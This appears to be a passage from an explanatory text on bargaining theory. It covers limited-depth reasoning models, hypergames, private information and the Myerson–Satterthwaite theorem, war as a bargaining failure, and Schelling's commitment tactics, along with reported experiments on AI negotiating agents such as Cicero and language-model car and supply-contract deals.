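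*Level-k* models assume that people stop after a limited number of steps of reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and picks any number, 50 on average. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and chooses two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player expects level-1 opponents and chooses about 22. In general, a level-k player chooses the best reply to level k − 1 opponents.

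*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) reports an experiment in which groups of 15 to 18 people played the game for a prize of 20 German marks a round. In the first round of the two-thirds version, the average was 36.73 and none of the 67 players chose 0. Nearly half of the choices were close to 33 or 22, and few went further. When Nagel changed the fraction to one-half, choices clustered around 25 and 12.5, which suggests that many players were calculating from a starting point of 50.

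Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each one. In the four groups guessing two-thirds of the average, median choices fell from between 28 and 35 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the last. The players didn't seem to be reasoning more deeply, since two steps from the previous round's average remained the most common depth throughout. Nagel found that simple trial and error was a better explanation, as players who had guessed too high or too low mostly corrected in the right direction. Play can therefore approach equilibrium without anyone working it out, but only if people get several tries, and in many negotiations they don't.

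#### The cognitive hierarchy

A level-2 player in this scheme makes the odd assumption that everybody else is at exactly level 1. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let players expect a mixture. A player who takes *k* steps believes that the others take anywhere from 0 to *k* − 1 steps, and judges the relative numbers of these shallower players correctly. The player's only error is to overlook those who think as far or further. The model assumes that the share of players who take *k* steps is

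f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

where τ (tau) is the average number of steps. With τ = 1.5, about 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two and 19% take more. A two-step player then expects 40% of the others to average 50 and 60% to choose 33.3. That makes an overall average of 40, so the player chooses 26.7.

| Steps taken | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 |
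|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |

In the right-hand column, even very deep thinkers stay above 22, because they allow for all the people who think less.

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for 24 sets of guessing-game data and found a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. The estimate was 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. In another version of the game, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 roughly doubled the estimate. Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a working value for new games. The model predicted poorly in three of 13 games from one experiment, where many players chose an equilibrium strategy that no number of steps would lead to.

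#### Replying to real people

In Nagel's two-thirds groups, the best first-round number was about 25. A player who had worked out the equilibrium and chosen 0 would have lost to someone who had taken only two steps of reasoning. Choosing 0 is the best reply only if the others are expected to choose 0 too. A player does best by thinking one step further than the others, which requires estimating how far they will go.

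Camerer and colleagues measured how much such an estimate could raise a player's earnings. For five sets of experiments, they calculated what a player would have earned by giving the best reply to each theory's forecast, and compared this with the participants' average earnings and with what a perfect forecaster would have earned. A player using the cognitive hierarchy's forecasts would have gained between 17% and 71% of the possible improvement. Equilibrium forecasts did worse in all five sets, with at most 39%, and in one set a player who relied on them would have earned less than the participants did on average. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey of this literature by Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), also reports that models with limited steps of reasoning often predict people's first response to a game better than equilibrium does.

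Facing a single opponent doesn't necessarily make people more strategic. With two players, the lower number always wins the guessing game, so choosing 0 can never be a mistake. Even so, 24 students at a community college chose 54 on average.

### Players who see different games

Players can disagree about which game they are in, as well as about what the other will do. Peter Bennett introduced the term *hypergame* for such situations in 1977, according to *Hypergame Theory* (Kovach, Gibson and Lamont, 2015). A player may be wrong about the others' preferences, about the moves open to them, or even about who is playing. Each player acts sensibly within the game they see, which can make them look irrational to somebody who sees a different one.

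*A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) describes a version of rock-paper-scissors in which player 2 doesn't know that Scissors exists. To player 2, Paper beats Rock and draws with itself, so player 2 does better with Paper whatever player 1 does. If player 1 assumes that both players see the full game, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time, which wins, draws and loses equally often against Paper. If player 1 knows that player 2 is unaware of Scissors, player 1 can play Scissors and win every time.

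The buyer who is unsure about the reserve price had both possibilities in mind and could shift probability from one to the other. Player 2 can't shift any probability to Scissors, because Player 2 gives it none to begin with and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. In the sale of the workshop, the counterpart is a buyer who has never considered that the owner could rent out the building instead of selling it. That buyer would keep attributing the owner's refusals to an ever higher reserve price.

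Early work applied the theory to past events. One classic study examined the fall of France in 1940, and *Aristotle's fallacy* (Giesen and Bennett, 1979) analysed decisions in the oil shipping business. In hindsight, an analyst can nearly always find some mistaken view of the game that makes a decision look reasonable. Hypergames are therefore better at explaining surprises than at predicting them, unless there is independent evidence of how each side saw the game.

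### Machines that model their opponents

A program that learns as it plays faces opponents that may be learning too. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", to take account of this. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable settings that determine how two programs play, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if the other program were going to stay the same. A LOLA learner raises

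V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the adjustment that the other program is about to make to raise its own payoff. That adjustment depends on how program 1 plays, so program 1 can influence it. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, ordinary learners tended to end up defecting. Two LOLA learners mostly came to cooperate as long as the other did, because each had found that rewarding cooperation teaches the other to cooperate. LOLA has a limited depth of its own, since it treats the opponent as an ordinary learner that doesn't look ahead in the same way.

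Cicero, a program that researchers at Meta presented in 2022, played Diplomacy against people. In this board game, seven players negotiate in private, make non-binding agreements, and then reveal their moves at the same time. Cicero predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation, and planned its own moves against those predictions. A language model then wrote messages to fit the plan. The designers kept the predictions close to how people play, since a program trained only against copies of itself might predict moves that no human would make. Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

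### Knowing what the other side wants, and using it

In Cicero, separate components predicted, planned and wrote, and the designers decided how each would use the others' results. An agent built on a general language model usually does all three in a single stream of text, so nothing guarantees that what it works out about the other side will affect its offers. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these inferences do affect offers.

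Their agents negotiated the sale of a car on ten terms, including price, model, delivery date, warranty and trade-in allowance. Each agent had its own randomly drawn weights for these terms, and its score was the weighted sum, scaled from 0 for the worst contract within its permitted range to 1 for its ideal contract. Neither agent saw the other's weights, but in some conditions an agent received a list that sorted the other's preferences into critical, important and flexible. Its instructions were to use these preferences as leverage and never to concede anything without getting something in return. Cosentino and colleagues ran 100 negotiations in each condition with the model Qwen3-235B and repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the Qwen results.

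| Who received the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.069, more than three times the statistical uncertainty in that difference. The seller's loss of 0.044 is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. An informed seller should have been able to gain at the buyer's expense, or at least not to lose. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer's gain was almost exactly the same.

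The informed agents had not ignored the list. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract what each agent's written reasoning assumed about the other side. They counted an assumption as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important preferences and got its direction right. Informed buyers passed 70% accuracy by the middle of the negotiation, while informed sellers improved more slowly. These scores are limited evidence of inference, because the informed agents were largely repeating the list. Agents without a list had to infer preferences from the conversation, and they did better than chance but clearly worse than the informed agents.

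The agents had trouble when they made offers. A good negotiator asks for something in return when offering what the other side wants. Cosentino and colleagues checked whether offers that moved towards what an agent thought the other side wanted also improved the terms that mattered most to the agent itself. On average they did not, and the agent's own position often got worse. Some of this is unavoidable, since a seller who gives way on price loses on a term that sellers usually care about. But sellers also gave way on other terms without compensation. Where the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its way in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior didn't get a noticeably higher price. The final price depended much more on the first price anybody mentioned than on how much either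 side cared about price.

The set-up may have encouraged this softness. The agents' instructions stressed that reaching a deal was important, and walking away was worth no more than the worst contract an agent could sign, so almost any agreement was better than none. An agent with a good outside option might have held out for more.

Cosentino and colleagues also tried to force the missing step by requiring both agents, before every offer, to name a term to concede and a term to demand in return, and combine them into a package. This did not bring the deals closer to the Pareto frontier. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. This is weak evidence of harm, because the no-deal rates of two groups of uninformed agents with the same instructions, one from each experiment, differed by more (13% and 5%).

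One exchange suggests why the packages didn't help. The buyer offered a down payment of 15% in return for a trade-in allowance of 7,000 dollars. The seller then offered accessories if the allowance went back to 5,000. Each package was reasonable by itself, but the seller's demand cancelled the buyer's request. Trading over several terms takes a plan for what to do if the other side says no, and the template required only the next offer.

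### What newer models change

Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 date from the first half of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, reports that more capable models realise more of the available surplus and sign fewer contracts that leave them worse off. Its agents reached a deal in 98.9% of cases and captured 95.4% of the surplus before counting the cost of delay. However, they took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 for a benchmark of ideal Bayesian bargainers. After counting the cost of delay, the agents kept 66% of the surplus and the benchmark kept 96%.

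Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested depth of reasoning in four newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They needed games in which each level of reasoning leads to a different move. In the ordinary demand game, the best reply to a demand of 60 is 40, and the best reply to 40 is 60 again, so a level-2 player looks just like a level-0 player. In their version, if the two demands total more than 20, the player with the lower demand still gets 80% of it. The best reply to 20 is then 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on.

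When the models were told how deeply their opponent reasoned, up to level 9, at least 80% of their moves in each of the four games were within one level of the right one. Sonnet 4.6 was often exactly one level short because it stopped reasoning a step too soon, not because it miscalculated a reply. In a second test, the models weren't told the opponent's level and had to work it out from 30 of its past moves, which included some random variation. They found the right reply in 80% to 90% of cases in one game, but in less than 3% in the demand game. They were right more often when they considered, in their written reasoning, what the opponent expected of them. Sonnet 4.6 did this in only 6% of trials, and was right in 40% of those compared with 19% of the rest.

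These models are therefore much better at replying to an opponent when the opponent's depth of reasoning is given than at inferring that depth from behaviour, which a negotiator usually has to do. Stronger reasoning may even widen the gap when the opponents are people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that larger models' opening guesses in the guessing game are lower, which puts them closer to equilibrium and further from human play, and that a model's level stays the same when the game is repeated. Against the players in Nagel's first round, an opening guess near 0 would have lost to a guess of 25.

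## Private information: why deals that would help both sides fail

The buyer of the workshop can lose the sale by misreading the owner, but deals also fail between players who reason perfectly and judge the odds correctly. The problem starts with *private information*, something relevant that one player knows and another does not, such as a seller's reserve price. Players could remove the problem by telling each other the truth, but each can usually gain by distorting it.

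### Two sealed offers

Suppose a seller owns an object worth *s* to them and *b* to the only buyer. Each knows their own value, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a simple way to trade. Both players write down a price in secret. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Otherwise, the seller keeps the object.

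If both wrote down their true values, every worthwhile sale would happen. But a buyer who faces an honest seller does best to offer only two-thirds of *b*. The low offer loses some sales, but those are the sales with little to gain, and it lowers the price in all the others. When each player allows for the other's shading, one equilibrium consists of two linear rules:

- the seller asks (2/3)*s* + 1/4;
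- the buyer offers (2/3)*b* + 1/12.

We can check the buyer's rule. Under the seller's rule, the asking price is equally likely to be anywhere between 1/4 and 11/12. If the buyer raises an offer *p* by a tiny amount, the extra sales this wins are each worth *b* − *p*. But the buyer also pays half the increase in every sale that would have happened anyway, and the chance of such a sale is proportional to *p* − 1/4. The two effects balance when

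*b* − *p* = (*p* − 1/4)/2

which gives *p* = (2/3)*b* + 1/12. The seller's rule follows in the same way.

The two sides trade only if *b* exceeds *s* by at least 1/4. A seller with a value of 0.4 asks 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers 0.48, so they lose a surplus of 0.2. If every worthwhile sale happened, the average gain per meeting would be 1/6. Under the linear rules it is 9/64, or 27/32 (about 84%) of that maximum. About 44% of worthwhile sales fail, and these are the ones with the smallest gains.

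The game has many other equilibria. In one, the players trade at a price of 1/2 or not at all. In another, the buyer always offers 0 and the seller always asks 1, and neither can gain by changing alone. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of equilibria, whose efficiency ranges from the best achievable to zero. People seem to do better than that range suggests. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight experiments in which participants captured a large part of the gains from trade and behaved roughly as the linear rules predict.

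### Why no procedure fixes this

One might hope that a cleverer procedure, with more rounds or a mediator, would rescue the missing sales. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none can rescue them all. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- one seller and one buyer bargain over one indivisible object;
- their values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a known range, with no gaps;
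- the two ranges overlap, so that it is uncertain whether a sale is worthwhile;
- both players are risk-neutral and value money in the same way however much they have;
- neither takes part if they expect to lose by it;
- nobody outside the deal adds money.

Under these assumptions, no bargaining game has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.

The first step of the proof shows that any bargaining game can be replaced by one in which both players report their values to a broker. Given an equilibrium of the original game, the broker works out what players with those values would have done and imposes the result. Lying to the broker would be the same as pretending to have a different value in the original game, which nobody gains by doing in equilibrium. So if no broker can bring about every worthwhile sale while leaving the players no reason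 to lie, no bargaining game can either.

Now suppose the broker arranges a sale whenever *b* is above *s*. If the price rose with the buyer's report, the buyer would report too little. The simplest way to keep the buyer honest is to charge the lowest value they could have reported and still got the object, which is *s*. Likewise, the seller must receive the highest value they could have reported and still made the sale, which is *b*. Each player then gains *b* − *s*, the entire surplus. The broker collects *s*, pays out *b*, and loses *b* − *s* on every sale. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the broker loses an average of 1/6 per meeting, which equals the average surplus from trade.

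Other payment schemes don't help. The need for honest reporting determines how fast a player's expected gain must change with their value, and voluntary participation sets the minimum from which it starts. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the smallest subsidy that would work in this example is 1/6, and that without one, the buyers and sellers who trade must differ in value by at least 1/2 on average, whatever the rules. If all worthwhile sales took place, the average difference would be only 1/3. The linear rules reach 1/2 and achieve the largest total gain of any unsubsidized procedure.

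| Procedure, values uniform on 0 to 1 | When a sale happens | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | *b* above *s* | 100% |
| Sealed offers, linear rules | *b* at least *s* + 1/4 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | *s* below 1/2, *b* above 1/2 | 75% |
| Buyer makes one final offer | *s* below *b*/2 | 75% |
| Broker who maximises own profit | *b* at least *s* + 1/2 | 50% |

In the last row, a broker who controls the only channel between the two sides makes the most money by blocking sales that they could have completed without a broker.

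#### Where the assumptions fail

Real markets often depart from these assumptions, sometimes in ways that help. If everybody knows that the owner's reserve price is either 200 or 260 and that the buyer would pay 300, any fixed price between 260 and 300 guarantees the sale. The sale can still fail if the buyer gambles on a lower offer, but the bargaining procedure causes that failure. Gaps in the range of values can also help. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose value is 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is 0 or 3. With the price set at 2, they trade whenever both would gain.

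Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption about money. If people want the object more when they are richer, efficient trade is possible as long as private information doesn't affect their preferences too strongly. The paper also lists earlier results under other assumptions. As the number of buyers and sellers grows, the waste shrinks toward zero, because one trader can hardly affect the price by shading a bid or an asking price. With only two traders, an outsider who knows nothing about their values can sometimes make efficient trade possible by covering the deficit.

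The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss when all its assumptions hold. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) settled this long-standing question in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proving that the best feasible procedure always secures at least half of the possible gain, and barely more for some distributions of values. That procedure may be very complicated and depend on exact knowledge of those distributions. A crude alternative, tossing a coin to decide who makes a single final offer, always achieves at least half as much as the best procedure. The guarantee of half the possible gain requires the two values to be independent. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) cites a proof that no fixed share of the gain is guaranteed when they are correlated.

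#### Used cars and eBay

At wholesale car auctions in the United States, the seller and the highest bidder start bargaining if the bidding stops below the seller's secret reserve price. In *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, Larsen (2020) used about 265,000 such negotiations to estimate what the cars were worth to each side. About 35% of the negotiations failed, and in more than half of these the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. The failures wasted between 12% and 23% of the available gains.

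Nearly all of that waste was avoidable. Larsen estimates that the best feasible procedure would have come within 9 to 59 dollars a car of perfect efficiency. Actual bargaining fell short of that procedure by 377 to 1,123 dollars for cars sold by dealers, and by 223 to 834 dollars for cars sold by rental companies, banks and other large owners. The ranges are wide because Larsen had to infer the sellers' values from their replies to offers. They still suggest that the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit was a minor problem in this market, and that most of the loss came from how people haggled. Freyberger and Larsen, in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets*, found more failure on eBay, where 37% of negotiations for the median product failed even though the buyer valued the item more than the seller did.

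### Cheap talk and costly delay

An owner who really needs 260 for the workshop wants the buyer to believe it. But an owner who would accept 200 gains by making the same statement, so a sensible buyer learns nothing from it. Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if it takes no money or effort to make and binds nobody. Cheap talk about one's own limits fails because both kinds of owner want the buyer to believe the same thing. It can work when different owners want the buyer to believe different things. For example, an owner who cares little about the moving date has no reason to hide this if admitting it wins a better price.

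Refusing an offer is more informative than claiming to have a high reserve price, because refusal delays the deal and delay reduces its value. Suppose the buyer again thinks reserve prices of 200 and 260 equally likely, but a second offer now takes so long to arrange that a deal reached then is worth only half as much to both sides. The buyer offers 230 now and will offer 260 if the owner refuses. An owner with a reserve price of 200 gains 30 by accepting now. Waiting would bring 60, but the delay halves it to 30, so this owner has no reason to wait. An owner with a reserve price of 260 would lose 30 by accepting and therefore refuses. The buyer can infer from a refusal that the reserve price is 260, because an owner with the lower reserve price loses more by waiting.

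When the owner's reserve price is 260, the delay that proves it destroys half of the surplus of 40, although both players would have preferred to agree on 260 at the start. A shorter wait would not prove the reserve price. If the buyer could return within a minute, an owner with a reserve price of 200 would refuse 230 too, and the buyer would have to offer nearly 260 straight away.

*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* extends this reasoning to a buyer and a seller who are both unsure of the other's value. They gradually reveal their values by how long they hold out, and reveal them faster when delay costs them more. Higher delay costs usually weaken a bargainer, but not for every distribution of values. Players may also wait because they hope to be mistaken for someone who never gives in, which turns the negotiation into a war of attrition.

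### War as a bargaining failure

War is an extreme case of costly disagreement. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war that would cost each side 10. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each, so any peaceful split that gives one side between 40 and 60 leaves both better off than war. In general, if the territory is worth 1, country A wins with probability *p*, and war costs the two countries c_A and c_B, both prefer any share for A between *p* − c_A and *p* + c_B to war. A stronger country can demand a larger share, but strength alone doesn't eliminate this range.

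In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) concluded that many familiar explanations for war are incomplete. There may be no world government to prevent war, and a country may expect to gain by fighting, but neither fact explains why the two sides don't agree on a split they would both prefer to fighting. Fearon considered three reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach such a deal.

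#### Private information and reasons to misrepresent it

If both countries were certain of victory, each would value war at 90, and no split of 100 could satisfy both. But rational leaders who learn that the other side is equally confident should ask what it knows that they don't. Disagreement can last only if each side holds information that the other lacks.

War is also possible when both sides agree about who is stronger. Suppose country A can make one demand for a share of the 100 at stake, and doesn't know whether war would cost country B 10 or 40, which are equally likely. B would accept a share of 40 if its cost is 10, and a share of 10 if its cost is 40. If A demands 60, B always gives in. If A demands 90, B gives in half of the time and otherwise fights, which leaves A with 40. Demanding 90 therefore gives A an average of 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65, so A does better to demand 90, even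 though this brings an even chance of war.

B can't prevent this by announcing that its costs are low, since it would make the same announcement if they were high. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. To be believed, a country has to do something it would avoid if it were bluffing. Steps such as mobilising troops or staking its leaders' reputation at home often work because they make war more likely.

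Sometimes a country hides its strength because revealing it would help its opponent. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Explaining this to the Russians might have won concessions, but it would also have given away part of Japan's advantage.

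#### Inability to commit

Two countries that know everything about each other may still fight if one of them can't be trusted to keep a bargain. Suppose the territory yields 100 this year and 100 next year, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. A war still costs each side 10. Country A is growing, and its chance of winning will rise from 20% this year to 90% next year.

If B fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150. If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year. Next year war will be worth only 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to B, so A will leave it nothing. B therefore attacks now, even if A would never attack. Both would prefer a deal that gave B 155 and A 45 to a war that gives them 150 and 30. But at least 55 of B's share would fall due next year, when A would have no reason to hand it over.

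A large advantage from striking first causes a similar problem. If whoever attacks wins 70% of the time, each side expects 60 from a surprise attack, and no split of 100 gives both sides 60. The two countries are then in a Prisoner's Dilemma. To avoid these failures, the players need a way to bind one of them in advance, or the rising country needs to hand over some of the sources of its strength.

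#### Indivisible stakes

Some prizes seem impossible to share, such as the Spanish throne in the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian war. Fearon accepted that indivisible prizes could in principle explain wars, but he doubted the explanation's importance because countries can usually pay compensation, link the dispute to other issues, or take turns. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that even an indivisible prize leaves room for agreement. In the example with an even chance of victory, tossing a coin for the whole prize would be worth 50 to each side, and war only 40. If the loser would fight rather than accept the result, the underlying problem is again the inability to commit.

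#### Does private information explain real wars?

Powell's main criticism is that theorists had relied too heavily on private information. Private information can plausibly explain why a war starts, but it is a poor explanation for why a war lasts, since each side usually knows the other well after a few years of fighting. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years.

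The approach also fits some cases badly. In the standard models, a country that knew exactly what its opponent wanted would always prefer a concession to war. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, British leaders became more certain about Hitler's aims, which made them more willing to fight. Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power, combined with the inability to commit, explain more of what the standard models leave out, though he doesn't deny that uncertainty shaped the 1930s.

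Two further objections concern how much the theory can predict. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. In the example where A demands 90, the model gives the odds of war but cannot be used to predict which disputes will end in war. Fearon later pointed out in *Fighting rather than Bargaining* that the two sides in the standard models keep making offers that the other might accept, whereas in many real wars they make no serious offers for long periods.

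### Private information between AI agents

In an experiment with AI agents, researchers can set what each side knows, which historians and economists have to infer. *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, whose overall efficiency results appeared above, had language models bargain over a supply contract. The seller makes a product for 30 a unit and the buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two sides take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Both know how much each side loses by waiting.

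A buyer who expects high demand has a reason to pretend it will be low, because a seller who believes the contract is very profitable will ask for more. Feng and colleagues worked out in 2015 how ideal players would handle this when the seller moves first. The seller's opening offer suits a high-demand buyer, who accepts. A low-demand buyer refuses and makes a counter-offer in round two, which the seller accepts. One round of delay separates the two kinds of buyer, much as it did with the workshop owner. When the buyer moves first, the opening offer reveals the demand and the players agree in round one.

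In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated with a copy of itself, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. The most capable models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, all from the second half of 2025. The agents were equally slow whether the seller or the buyer went first, although ideal players need an average of 1.50 rounds when the seller goes first and only 1.00 when the buyer does.

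Sellers typically opened by proposing about 60 units, halfway between the two levels of demand and wrong for both. This explains part of the delay, but not why agents were just as slow when the buyer opened, since buyers' first offers did differ by demand, at about 78 and 42 units. As in Larsen's car auctions, much of the loss seems to come from the haggling rather than from any limit that private information imposes.

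The value lost depends on how much each extra round is assumed to reduce a deal's value. When a deal kept 90% of its value to both sides after each extra round, the agents lost 25% of the surplus. When it kept only 40% for the buyer, they lost 39%. Delay accounted for 21 to 34 percentage points of these losses, and the small remaining loss came mostly from slightly wrong terms. These figures are best read as a stress test, since a round between two programs takes seconds.

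*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that more capable models reached better contracts but took longer to do so (3.25 rounds for the top three against 2.75 for the weakest three), so both groups kept about 65% of the surplus after losses from delay. Even the strongest agents left some gains unrealised.

Capability mattered far more for avoiding contracts that lose money, which every agent had been told to refuse. At least one side accepted such a contract in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, 0.6% of those between the middle group, and none of those between the top three. Most of these cases came from GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models in the study that don't reason step by step before answering. In 79% of the bad contracts, a buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods.

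## Commitment: gaining by giving up options

The growing country in Fearon's example ends up at war because it cannot bind itself. A *commitment* is a step that removes some of a player's own later options or makes them less attractive. In that example a commitment would help both countries, but in most bargaining a player uses a commitment to get a larger share, leaving less for the other.

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling traces the idea to graduate school. He saw it repeatedly during the five years he then spent in foreign-aid and military negotiations. A government that was free to accept the best terms it could get often conceded, because its partners knew it would rather concede than break off the talks, but a government could stand firm if its legislature had fixed the terms by law. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, shows that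 foreign aid, more than the rivalry with the Soviet Union, prompted Schelling's first essay on the subject in 1956.

### Winning at Chicken

If one driver in Chicken throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other, only one row of the table is left.

| | Other yields | Other holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

The other driver now gets 2 by yielding and 0 by holding, and therefore yields. The driver without a steering wheel gets 4, compared with an average of 2.67 in the mixed equilibrium and 3 if both had yielded. The other driver's payoff falls from 2.67 to 2.

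The first driver gains by becoming less able to avoid a crash. Schelling concluded that wealth, intelligence and military power are not always advantages in bargaining. A rich buyer who can easily pay more has trouble convincing a seller that an offer is final. A man at the door who threatens to stab himself unless he gets 10 dollars is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

### Threats, promises and warnings

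The driver's commitment is *unconditional* because it fixes one action whatever the other player does. Threats and promises instead fix a response to the other player's action, so they are useful when the other player moves first. In Rasmusen's market-entry game, an incumbent that could bind itself to fight any entrant would keep the entrant out and earn 300. An unconditional commitment to slash its price would also keep the entrant out, but the incumbent would then earn nothing from its monopoly.

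A promise can bring about cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which player 1 moves first and player 2 replies. Without a promise, player 2 will defect whatever player 1 does, so player 1 defects too and each gets 1. If player 2 can make a binding promise to answer cooperation with cooperation, player 1 cooperates and each gets 3. Player 2 should also point out that defection will meet with defection, which is only a *warning* because player 2 would defect in that case anyway. Telling trespassers that you will call the police is also a warning, but telling them that you will shoot is usually a threat, because you would not otherwise want to do it.

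| Move | Example | What the player has to make binding |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional commitment | "I will hold, whatever you do" | One action |
| Threat | "If you enter, I will fight" | A costly reply to defiance |
| Promise | "If you cooperate, so will I" | A costly reply to compliance |
| Warning | "If you defect, so will I" | Nothing |

Slantchev (2014) points out in *National Security Strategy* that someone who makes a threat bears a loss if it fails, while someone who makes a promise bears a loss if it succeeds. An unnecessarily generous promise therefore wastes money, but someone who makes an unnecessarily harsh threat loses nothing as long as it works.

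Promises can be as hard to make binding as threats. A kidnapper who has lost his nerve may want to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would promise not to identify him, but neither has a way to make that promise binding. Schelling used the same reasoning to explain why companies benefit from a legal "right" to be sued, since few people would lend money to a company they couldn't take to court.

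Schelling argues in *The Art of Commitment* that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target, as long as the target believes it. This seems to contradict Nash's theory, in which a threat raises a player's share only if it would hurt the other side more. The two theories differ in what the threatener demands. Nash's players still have to negotiate the terms after making their threats, so both sides' losses from disagreement affect the split. Schelling's threatener attaches the threat to one specific demand, so the target only has to decide whether complying or refusing would be worse.

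### What a commitment needs

The other player has to see the commitment. Suppose the first driver secretly disables the steering, while the other still holds with probability 1/3, as in the mixed equilibrium. The first driver gets 4 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2.67, which is no better than before. Collisions now occur in one case in three instead of one in nine. Slantchev illustrates the mistake with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a device that will automatically poison the atmosphere after a nuclear attack, but has not told the Americans.

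The other player also has to understand the commitment and believe it. A robber who speaks only a foreign language is hard to threaten, and so is a small child. Disbelief is especially dangerous when the commitment is real. In Slantchev's example, a president has left the approval of a treaty to a hostile Congress. A foreign dictator, who can't imagine that a legislature could stop a president, keeps pressing for terms that the president can't grant.

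A commitment that its maker can easily undo has little effect. If the first driver has a spare steering wheel, the other can hold and wait for the first to fit it. A large enough penalty for yielding can replace destroying the wheel. Against an opponent who holds, a player gets 2 by yielding and 0 by holding, so the penalty must be above 2 to make holding the better choice.

The value of a commitment also depends on its timing. If the other driver has already thrown out a steering wheel, a driver who does the same gets a payoff of 0 instead of 2. Schelling imagined a society in which any offer made with the words "cross my heart" was absolutely binding. The first such offer would end the bargaining, provided that it left the other side slightly better off than no deal. If people had to bargain by letter, however, each might sign a binding offer before receiving the other's, and if the two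 offers were incompatible, there would be no deal.

Even a commitment that meets all these requirements can fail if its maker has misjudged what the other side can accept. Suppose the workshop's owner, who would sell for 200, thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be 260 or 300. A binding demand of 299 gains 99 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 49.5 on average. A binding demand of 259 gains 59 for certain. Private information is therefore a reason to commit to more modest terms, and a player who knows very little about the other side may do better to stay flexible.

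### When the other side sees imperfectly

In practice, the other side may learn of a commitment only through a report that is occasionally wrong. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed that even a small chance of error can eliminate the advantage of moving first.

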